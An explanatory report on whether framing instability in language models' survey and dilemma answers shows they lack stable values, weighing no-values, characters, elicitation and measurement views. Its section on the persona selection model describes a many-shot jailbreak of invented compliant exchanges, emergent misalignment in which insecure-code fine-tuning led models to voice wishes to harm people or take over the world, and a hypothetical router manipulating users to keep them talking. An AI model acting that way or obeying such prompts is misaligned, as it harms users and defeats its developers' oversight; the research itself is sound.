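# Whether framing instability shows that language models lack stable values

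## The question, the four answers and the terms needed

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To find out what a model favours or condemns, researchers mostly give it a survey question or a moral dilemma and record the reply. The reply often changes when they alter only the wording, the form the answer has to take, or the task around the question. Framing instability means that the reply changes in this way while the choice itself stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether it shows that language models lack stable values. The answer matters to developers because some now train their models towards a written description of a character and its values, and they need some way to tell whether the training worked.

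Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in *STONIC*. They gave GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a social situation with five ready-made responses. When the model rated each response on its own, it gave the highest rating to one about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between two responses at a time, it chose a different one over each of the other four, regardless of the order in which the pair appeared. When it wrote its own reply, it discussed legal options, safety and regaining control.

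It is hard to tell from these results what GLM-4.7 favours. Its choices were hardly random, given eight wins out of eight. But they were consistent only within one way of asking and changed between ways, and an average of the three results would describe none of them.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Picking tokens this way is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that after a question about euthanasia the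 network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. At temperature 1, about six in ten replies will be "yes". At 0.5, about seven in ten will be. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so every reply is "yes".

Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that the same prompt yields the same reply. Chetvergov and colleagues did this, so random sampling does not explain GLM-4.7's three answers. But at temperature zero, if a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.52 to 0.48, the recorded answer flips although the network's output has hardly changed. Researchers can see that the shift is small by comparing the probabilities themselves, as Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) did for multiple-choice questions in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*

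Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network only to predict text, using books, news articles, code and web forums. The result is a base model, which will continue a speech or an online quarrel in the style of whoever seems to be writing. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers feed the network dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the post-trained network still predicts text, but now predicts what one particular character would reply. A character here is a simulated speaker (many papers write "persona") with its own traits and values. The Assistant is the character whose replies a post-trained model produces in conversation.

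### Three ways of asking

A question about euthanasia can be put to a model in different formats. On a rating scale, the model returns a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a prompt of this type, which also forbids any explanation. In a forced choice, the model has to pick one of the options given, such as "yes" or "no" to "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" In the open-ended form, the model writes a free-form answer, and a person or a second model then classifies it as support, opposition or neither.

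These response formats collect different information. A model can give two rival acts the same high rating, because rating one highly doesn't limit how it rates the other. A forced choice makes the model rank them and take a side where it might otherwise have stayed neutral. Open-ended text leaves room for neutrality, but the result then depends on who or what classifies the text. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, reviews studies that disagree on whether forced choice makes a model's leanings look stronger or weaker.

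Changing the form of a question can also change its meaning. *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark of discussions between role-playing models, converts a ten-point survey item on euthanasia into the statement that euthanasia can be justified. Someone who answers 3 on the scale could consistently agree with that statement, because it is true if euthanasia is justified in only some cases, while the scale measures how far the justification extends. In that case, a mismatch between the two answers would not be framing instability.

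### Four kinds of variation

If a researcher gives a model the same prompt twenty times at temperature 1, the replies will differ. This variation is background noise rather than framing instability, because the prompt has not changed. A researcher has to measure this noise before attributing a shift in replies to a change in the prompt.

A format effect is a shift caused by features with no bearing on the question, such as the order of the options or the type of answer scale. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

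Paraphrase changes the words of a question but keeps its meaning. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is usually not hard. Moore and colleagues read 657 English items on controversial topics and threw out three paraphrases that had altered the meaning. In one discarded pair, one version asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship and the other asked whether doing so was its responsibility. They treat "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and "Should euthanasia be legal?" as related questions rather than paraphrases, and expect the answers to be less consistent, because a person can object to an act without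 wanting a law against it.

Order and wording often change together, which makes the cause of a shift easy to misread. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that this has happened with moral dilemmas, where models lean towards "yes" or "no" for reasons unrelated to any shift in moral judgment. The size of a shift also matters. In the experiments in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), changing the prompt mostly altered how strongly a model endorsed or rejected a value, without switching it from one to the other. A move from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale is much weaker evidence against a stable value than a move from 3 to 8.

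The remaining kind is the context effect, a shift caused by the task or situation in which the same choice appears. The euthanasia question may come up in a questionnaire, in a request for an opinion column, or in a message from a user whose mother is dying.

Some changes of context ought to change the answer. A doctor who values her patients' right to decide will stop treatment when a lucid patient asks her to but continue when a delirious patient uses the same words, and the same value explains both acts. The test is whether the new detail gives a reason that bears on the choice. An emergency may well give such a reason, whereas the letter that labels an option does not. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) includes scenarios with civil unrest, a natural disaster and no emergency. A model that accepts a curfew after an earthquake and rejects it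 in a quiet week has not contradicted itself, because the two situations present different choices.

Many cases fall between the option letter and the earthquake. Moore and colleagues expect a person who speaks two languages well to answer a question and its translation the same way. But a question about legalisation asked in Japanese may also suggest that the person asking lives under Japanese law, which could make a different answer sensible. A request for an opinion column is harder still to classify, because a writer can argue for a view without holding it. Much of the disagreement over framing instability is about whether the changes in cases like these are irrelevant or give a reason to answer differently.

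### What counts as a value, and whose it would be

In this report, a value is a lasting disposition to rank some outcomes or acts above others that shows across situations and guides conduct. "Lasting" excludes a preference that ends with the prompt that produced it. "Across situations" excludes a habit that appears in only one format, such as picking whichever option comes first. "Guides conduct" excludes a principle that appears in a model's questionnaire answers but does not affect how it carries out tasks.

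The definition does not require consciousness. It also does not say how much consistency a value requires, and theories of value differ on this. Moore and colleagues assume that some consistency is necessary for having a value. Consistency alone cannot be sufficient, because a program that always prints "yes" is perfectly consistent but values nothing.

A disposition has to belong to something, and with language models there are several candidates. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the main ones, and *The Artificial Self* has a similar list. Three matter here:

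- The network, meaning the architecture and the trained weights, which are the same in every conversation.
- The Assistant, a character that the network produces again and again across conversations.
- A single conversation, meaning the network as it runs through one exchange, with everything said so far available to it.

The physical machine is a poor candidate because different parts of one conversation may run on computers in different cities, and one computer may serve many conversations at once.

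The same result can be evidence against stable values in one of these bearers but not in another. Suppose a model defends euthanasia in one conversation and condemns it in the next, though nothing relevant to the question has changed. That is evidence against a stable value in the network, but not against a stable value within each conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the network as the thing we talk to partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. A researcher who asks each version of a question in a new conversation cannot learn whether the answers would have stayed the same within one.

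The Assistant is harder to test. When a user tricks a model into talking like a villain, it is natural to say that another character has taken over and the Assistant's values haven't changed. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to speak of a character's beliefs, goals and values even where it would be risky to attribute any to the network. But if every awkward answer can be attributed to another character, no answer can count against the claim that the Assistant has stable values. Anyone who makes that claim has to say beforehand how to recognise the Assistant.

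### Four interpretations

The no-values view holds that nothing behind a model's answers counts as a value. The model continues a text in whatever way the prompt makes likely, and a preference that appears under one wording and disappears under another is a product of the wording.

On the characters view, the network can simulate many speakers, and the prompt affects which of them answers. Each speaker may have fairly steady values, with answers shifting because the speaker changes. Post-training makes the Assistant by far the most likely speaker, but the others can still appear.

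On the elicitation view, the language model has lasting preferences, but any single prompt measures them with a lot of error. Researchers can reduce the error by combining answers to many prompts, for instance by fitting a utility model. A utility model assigns each outcome a number and uses these numbers to predict which of two outcomes the language model will choose.

On the measurement view, the questionnaires are at fault. Psychologists designed them for people and tested them on people, and their reliability (the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree) and validity (the degree to which they measure what they are said to measure) may not carry over to language models. This view leaves open whether models have values.

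A model's answers alone may not be enough to decide between these views, so some researchers also study the network's internal activity. A probe is a simple statistical model used to estimate a property, such as a preference, from that activity. Steering means changing the activity directly to see whether the behaviour changes. If researchers could still detect a preference with a probe while the model's answers shifted, that would be some evidence against the no-values view. The evidence would be stronger if steering the preference also changed what the model did.

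More than one of the four answers can be true of the same model. A questionnaire can be invalid for a model that also switches characters, and the Assistant could have firm values that clumsy prompts elicit poorly. The no-values view and the elicitation view contradict each other only when they concern the same bearer and the same subject, since a model could have a settled disposition about one subject and none about another. In 2024, Moore and colleagues found that chat models, much like their human participants, gave steady answers about women's rights and unsteady ones about euthanasia, while base models were about equally consistent on every topic. So the explanation that fits a base model may not fit the assistant that developers made from it.

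## The view that there are no underlying values

Someone who thinks that no values lie behind a model's answers can argue from framing instability in three steps:

1. If a value produced a model's answers to a question, the answers would stay the same when only the wording or format of the question changed.
2. The answers do not stay the same.
3. So no value produced the answers.

The argument is valid. Researchers have mostly tested whether models' answers stay the same when questions are reworded, because they can find that out by asking. To conclude from a changed answer that a value is missing, one must also assume that a value would survive rewording, and no number of changed answers can establish that. Even then, the conclusion covers only the answers that changed.

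### Sixty-two political statements

Röttger and colleagues made an early case for this view in February 2024. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. The test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Twelve earlier papers had used the test on language models, ten of them with prompts meant to force the model to pick an option.

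Without such a prompt, most models would not pick an answer. Four of the ten models never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95 the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, in 63 it argued both sides, and in only 6 it refused outright. When the prompt added that the user would lose their job if the model did not answer, GPT-3.5 answered at least four statements in five, GPT-4 still answered almost none, and the Llama 2 models from Meta largely stopped answering. Röttger and colleagues argue that if researchers have to force a model to take a side, the side it takes is poor evidence about its politics.

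They then took the two models that answered most readily, GPT-3.5 and the small Mistral 7B, and tried ten near-identical versions of the opening question. Mistral's answers contradicted each other on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5's on 23. Changing the wording could move each model's position by more than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Finally, they asked for free text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post or a podcast contribution. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23.

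All 42 of those reversals ran from agreement to disagreement. If the answers were arbitrary, some should have gone the other way. The one-sided pattern suggests a bias tied to the format, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement in a questionnaire or of disagreeing in essays. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make claims about particular settings rather than about a model as a whole, and they note that on some statements the models gave the same opinion however the question was put.

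### Survey scales and cover letters

Researchers also give models international surveys and report which country's population the models most resemble. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such reports are reliable, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They set the temperature to zero for the main experiments and ran every query three times.

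One experiment used 180 survey questions with four-point scales, such as "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers reversed the scale, and separately changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's text. They converted the answers to a range from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. One step on a four-point scale is a third of the range, so the average shift would be roughly 0.114 if one answer in three moved by one step. The change of format often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114.

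This is a serious problem for claims that a model answers like a Brazilian rather than a Japanese respondent, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no leaning at all. Countries differ little on this measure, so a modest shift can change which country a model resembles without reversing many of its answers. The comparison also doesn't account for how much people's own answers would change on a reversed scale.

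For a less direct test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job-application letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. GPT-4o produced 100 pairs for each of the six dimensions of national culture defined by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The five models then rated the 600 pairs as if they were hiring. The researchers varied whether a model compared the two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, whether the model explained its reasoning first, and whether the prompt cast it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

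The effects varied widely. On a range from -1 to 1, asking for reasoning first moved the ratings by 0.77 for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term outlooks, but by only 0.015 for letters that contrasted attitudes to hierarchy. Switching between comparing letters and rating them singly never moved the ratings by more than 0.17. Of these two changes, asking for reasoning produced the larger shifts, but it is also harder to call cosmetic. A model that writes out its reasons has more text to base its rating on, and a different rating may reflect those reasons. The three roles raise a similar doubt. The researchers chose them because they should not lead to different views of a letter's quality, but a career coach and an employer read a letter for different purposes.

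The word "randomness" in the title fits another experiment best. Each of five models answered a 24-question survey as if it came from each of 13 countries, which produced 65 simulated countries. The researchers grouped these countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then grouped them again using only some of the dimensions. With few dimensions, the two groupings matched about as well as chance would produce, but the same was true of the human survey data. As more dimensions were added, agreement rose above 0.8 for both models and people, where 1 is a perfect match. A few cultural dimensions predict the others poorly in people too, so the result does not distinguish models from people. The experiment also tests how models imitate national populations, so it provides little evidence about any leanings of their own.

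The models were poor at imitating people from different countries. When they were prompted to answer like people from 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Automatic prompt tuning cut this ratio to 1.94.

### An option to be indifferent

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a published result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, on the basis of forced choices, that GPT-4o values human lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in every possible pairing and in both directions. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, a ranking of countries appeared, as in the original. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that option every time, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. (They averaged ratings, whereas the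 original work fitted utility curves, so this is not an exact repetition.)

They conclude that a model's outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". But the result has other possible explanations. GPT-4o could have a slight preference that shows only when it can't stay neutral, or post-training could have taught it to give the egalitarian answer whenever it is available. Choosing "No preference" in every pairing is also about as stable as an answer can be. A person who always said that lives count equally wherever they are would seem to value equality. So the case study is evidence against one claim about what GPT-4o values, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-4o values nothing.

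In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested neutral options on 24 models. They ranked 16 values for each model twice, once from its abstract comparisons of the values and once from its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. When they let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and dropped those replies, the two rankings agreed much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This improvement would be hard to explain if the decided answers were as arbitrary as the undecided ones. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many rarely took a side, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

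### The reply from Moore and colleagues

In July 2024 Moore and colleagues disputed the premise that models' answers are unstable. They had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting paraphrases and translations. For each wording, they recorded the probability the model being tested gave to each option. They then found the distribution closest to all of these and averaged the distances from it, using a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A score of 0 means the probabilities never changed. With two options, a model that switches between being certain of "yes" and certain of "no" scores about 0.46.

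They also gave some of the questions to people. On related questions about one topic, the 84 human participants averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19. On paraphrases, which a separate group of 81 people answered, the large models were again about as consistent as people or more so. Mistral 7B, one of the two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with paraphrases, is much smaller than these models, so size may explain part of the disagreement.

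However, the comparison with people is skewed in the models' favour. Moore and colleagues had only a "yes" or "no" from each person, so when someone wavers and changes sides, it counts as a complete reversal. Models were scored on the probabilities they gave each answer, so a model can change sides and still score as nearly consistent if those probabilities barely move. A model that gave each option 50% every time would score as perfectly consistent despite favouring neither side.

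The scores were good except on contested topics. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Jared Moore, the first author, said in *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that because models are so inconsistent on controversial topics, "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them". He added that inconsistency is often welcome, because people may want a model to represent a range of views.

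Moore applies the three-step argument one topic at a time, which is more defensible than applying it to a whole model. But the euthanasia score compares answers to related questions rather than to paraphrases of one question, so a model with a settled view could also get that score. The human participants were inconsistent on euthanasia too, so the same rule would imply that they have no view on it.

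### Results from newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in all of these 2024 and 2025 studies. Researchers who have repeated parts of the work on later models mostly find that a model's broad position stays the same but its exact position changes.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the 62 Political Compass statements to five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. All 15 placements fell on the economic left, and all except GPT-3.5 in French fell on the libertarian side. GPT-3.5's economic score also went from -5.7 to -0.9 in French. GPT-5.2's moved much less, from -5.7 to -7.4, but that was still more than twice the variation between repeated runs. Such shifts are large enough to make comparisons between models unreliable. Switching from English to Spanish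 or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models on each axis.

A larger audit, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Sakhawat and colleagues gave three questionnaires to 26 models and varied the wording. Differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores. Wording alone cannot explain this result, although the models could differ in fixed habits, such as always preferring mild options, rather than in values.

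*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) is the closest successor to the survey experiment of Khan and colleagues. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models ten survey questions under 30 system prompts. For each model and question, they compared the noise, meaning the variation across random seeds and prompts, with the spread between models. A model failed the test when the noise was larger, which happened in 49 of 117 cases. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the set, failed on one. The test measures whether a researcher can tell models apart, so a model can fail simply because the others give similar answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of 29 alternative prompts, but the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, which suggests moves of a point or two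 rather than reversals.

Most of these studies don't compare rewording with changes that alter the meaning, but *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) does. Three frontier models made decisions about clinical cases, and the researchers reworded the phrases that carried the ethical content. Decisions changed less than 9% of the time on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% when the same prompt was repeated. When the researchers reversed the content, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred B, the rate rose sharply. For these models and cases, decisions depended much more on the meaning of the text than on its wording.

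The most recent models also give steady judgments on public policy. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6 to score 40 actions by American presidents from -5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Two runs of the same Claude model on the same day gave scores of opposite sign less than 1% of the time, compared with almost 4% for Gemini. These results have only limited relevance to the dispute, because Vasilyev never changed the wording and asked the chatbots to judge the effects of each action from evidence.

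Some newer results count against stability. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that the order of the options still affected the answers of all three instruction-tuned models it tested. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) placed the same choices inside different writing tasks, such as a news article or a school essay. Changing the task affected five models' choices far more than paraphrasing did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five. Changes of task now support the no-values view better than changes of wording do, but a new task may give the model a reason to answer differently.

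### From an unreliable test to an absent value

Khan and colleagues claim that survey-based evaluations of models are unreliable, not that models have no values. They write that stability may hold in particular circumstances, and that nobody should take their results to show that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid". An unreliable evaluation cannot be used to determine what a model values, or whether it values anything.

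The argument that an unreliable test shows the absence of a value assumes that a model with the value would give the same answer when the question is reworded. As stated, that assumption is false. Suppose a model's answer depends on its leaning on the content of the question and on a push from the format, both measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Let the leaning be +0.5, and let the format add 1 when "yes" comes first and subtract 1 when it comes second. The totals are 1.5 and -0.5, so the model says "yes" with a probability of 82% in one order and 38% in the other. At temperature zero the recorded answer flips, though the leaning is the same in both orders.

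With no leaning at all, the probabilities would be 73% and 27%, and the answer would flip in the same way. A researcher therefore can't use the flip to tell the two models apart. The average over both orders does distinguish them, since it is +0.5 for the model with a leaning and zero for the model without one.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a model of this general kind, taken from economics, to choices that a language model makes with a single token. It treats coherence about the economic content of a choice and indifference to irrelevant features as separate properties, and finds that they do not always occur together. To check their method, the researchers trained an open model to each of two known levels of risk aversion. The method recovered both levels from choices among options the model had not seen in training.

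An advocate of the no-values view can make a reasonable argument without demanding perfect invariance. A language model learns from text by people who disagree about almost everything, so it can produce either side of a dispute without favouring one. If reordering two options is enough to change the model's answer, any leaning it has is too weak to guide much of its conduct, and there is little reason to call that leaning a value. This seems a fair description of Llama 3 on euthanasia.

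This version of the argument applies only where answers shift, and many of them don't. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) examines the general question of whether a stable core of values governs a model's outputs or they are merely random. Its evidence is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries when the researchers ran each one five times at a low temperature. But the task was to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. Several emojis may fit a tweet equally well, so alternating between them is not evidence about a model's values.

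The advocate could reply that steady answers are only text prediction too. That may well be how the network produces them, but this report uses "value" to mean a disposition, whatever mechanism produces it. Anyone who denies that a model with steady answers about women's rights has a value on that subject would have to show that the disposition affects only its questionnaire answers and not how it carries out other tasks.

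## The view that a model simulates a mixture of characters

The three-step argument against values assumes that all of a model's answers come from one source, so a contradiction between two answers counts against any value behind both. On the characters view, the two answers can come from different characters. A novelist can write a priest who condemns euthanasia and a nurse who defends it, and readers don't conclude that the two lack convictions. The characters that a language model produces may likewise have convictions even when they contradict each other.

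### Simulators and role-play

The idea goes back at least to *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about networks trained only to predict text. janus compares such a network to the laws of physics, which govern both a saint and a thief but don't share the aims of either. A network that predicts text well can continue the speech of a character with any goals, or of two enemies in the same scene. janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model's skill at prediction limits how competent its characters can be but doesn't determine their goals. The argument is based on the training objective rather than on experiments, and it applies most directly to base models, because post-training rewards a network for more than prediction.

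In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) think that a chatbot keeps open a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, instead of picking one at the start. They call this set a superposition and compare it to a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot told to think of an object makes up each answer as the game goes on, keeping it consistent with the earlier ones, so several objects remain possible until late in the game. Shanahan and colleagues do not claim that the network explicitly represents these characters.

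Kovač and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, apply the idea to values. They argue against thinking of a model as an individual with values of its own, citing evidence that changes of context can unintentionally shift the values it expresses. They also propose measuring how reliably a given technique makes a model adopt a perspective that the researcher has chosen. A model might adopt any perspective on request and still rarely shift by accident, like a good actor who can play anyone but is hard to knock out of character.

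### The mixture as a formula

The view can be written as a sum over characters:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(answer | character)

The first factor is the weight the prompt gives a character, and the second is how likely that character is to give the answer. *R²A* (2026), a paper on matching a model's persona to its task, uses a similar formula with an integral instead of the sum. It calls the first factor selection and the second realization, and notes that the formula describes behaviour and does not require the network to have a separate part for each.

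Suppose a network simulates only two characters, and a user asks one question about euthanasia and one about abortion. Character A says yes to each with probability 0.9, and character B with probability 0.1. The prompt makes the two characters equally likely, and the same character answers throughout the conversation. Both answers are then yes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 41%. Each answer is yes half the time, so if they were independent, both would be yes 25% of the time.

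The result is the same if the network never picks a character, as Shanahan and colleagues suppose. After a first yes, Bayes' rule raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the second answer is also yes is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Since the first yes had a probability of 50%, the probability of two yeses is again 41%. A researcher therefore can't tell from the answers whether the network chose a character at the start or narrowed the possibilities as it went along.

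Suppose that one framing gives A a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.3. The yes rate falls from 74% to 34% on both questions. At temperature zero, a researcher would record two reversals, although neither character has changed its views. The size of each shift is the change in A's weight multiplied by the gap between the two characters on that question, which here is 0.5 × 0.8. On a question where A and B agree, changing the framing has no effect. Where the gap is 0.2, the yes rate moves by 10 percentage points.

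So the characters view predicts that if a framing moves the answer about euthanasia, it will also move the answer to every other question on which the same characters disagree, in proportion to how much they disagree. The no-values view doesn't predict this. A researcher can look for these shared shifts even when each question gets its own conversation. But the excess of matching answers appears only when both questions are in the same conversation, where the network in the example would answer yes to both 41% of the time, rather than the 25% expected in separate conversations.

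### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, published in February 2026, applies this idea to chatbots. All three authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they say that most of the idea is not new. The model makes four claims:

1. Training on text gives a network a distribution over characters. It includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative.
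2. Post-training acts as evidence about which hypothesis is right. Each example adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and takes weight from those that predicted the opposite.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of the prompt continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. To predict what a chatbot will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do, as the trained network models it.

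Marks and colleagues say the Assistant need not be a single, coherent character across contexts. They use this to explain a known attack, in which a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the Assistant obeys one harmful request after another. On their account, these exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything, so the network produces another compliant reply. The same reasoning could explain why an answer about values changes with the text that precedes it, or with the task, as Trhlik and colleagues found.

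This view explains some kinds of framing instability better than others. A request for a sermon is evidence about who is speaking, but relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)" provides almost none, and Oh and Demberg found that such changes also shift moral judgments. To account for these shifts, a defender has to say that the network simulates the Assistant imperfectly. Marks and colleagues explain some other odd behaviour this way. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered no, and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the network was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it is knowledgeable. This explanation may be right, but a defender would have to specify beforehand what counts as an imperfect simulation.

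### What a model learns from a narrow lesson

The main evidence for the persona selection model comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. Marks and colleagues predict that the network will in effect infer what sort of character would give each reply, and will make the Assistant more like that character in general.

Experiments by Betley and colleagues fit this prediction. They trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On the persona selection model, it happens because someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training gives malicious versions of the Assistant more weight.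 Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by claiming that the United States has 38 states.

Stronger evidence comes from a variation on the first experiment, in which researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it. The broad misalignment did not appear. The model had learned to write almost the same code, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment in the first experiment. The two versions differ in what the reply implies about the speaker, since an assistant that writes insecure code on request is only following instructions.

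A model can also learn how a character behaves from descriptions. One model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. This is easier to understand if the network stores facts about characters and uses them to predict what each would say.

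A sceptic can object that people fitted these explanations to results they already knew. If the models trained on insecure code had stayed benign, an advocate could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones. The objection has some force, but less than it seems to, because malice, however rare among people who write bad code, is more common among them than among people who write good code. Training on insecure code should therefore make the model more malicious, even if it remains mostly benign. An advocate would have had even more trouble explaining the opposite result for the bird names. But the theory predicts only which traits will gain weight, not how much they will gain or which will dominate when the examples fit several kinds of speaker.

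### A wide mixture and a narrow one

Base models and chatbots differ in which characters they mix. A base model given the opening of a bishop's sermon will condemn euthanasia, but after a few posts from a right-to-die forum, it will probably defend it. The two speakers share almost no views on euthanasia, and the prompt can shift nearly all the weight in the mixture from one to the other. In that case, the network has no lasting preference of its own about euthanasia, even if the simulated bishop has one.

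For a chatbot, the candidates are mostly versions of one character, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes the Assistant as pure role-play before post-training, and as a more tailored but still enacted, human-like persona afterwards. If the post-training examples all supported the same position on women's rights, every version of the Assistant that kept much weight would agree on that topic, so shifting weight between them would not change the answer. If the examples contained little about euthanasia, the remaining versions could still disagree about it. This would explain the contrast between these two topics that Moore and colleagues found in chat models but not in base models. But they did not set out to test this explanation, and others fit the pattern too.

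The characters view is therefore compatible with a chatbot having stable values. The Assistant has a stable value wherever its likely versions agree, provided it also acts accordingly. It is less clear how to describe the cases where they disagree. There could be a single Assistant whose view the network has not settled, much as a novelist may not have decided whether the detective drinks, or several Assistants with firm and different views. The formula is the same for both descriptions, and on either one, nobody can say what the Assistant values on that topic until something in the conversation decides it.

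It is also unclear whether the Assistant is a single character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents by one speaker. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values have to be consistent, so that persona and situation together predict what they do. The paper raises the worry that post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the result may have values nobody intended. Such an Assistant could be scrupulous about medical advice and careless about money because the two habits came from different people. Under the paper's definition, an Assistant with inconsistent values would not be a persona.

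### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, so they set out a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, behind a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism, which they call a router, for picking which character to simulate. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest, which would keep users talking even if none of the characters had that aim.

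Framing instability would be harder to interpret if a model had a router that selects which character to simulate. The characters' answers would contradict each other, but the choice between characters would follow a lasting disposition. A researcher who checked only whether the answers agreed would miss that disposition.

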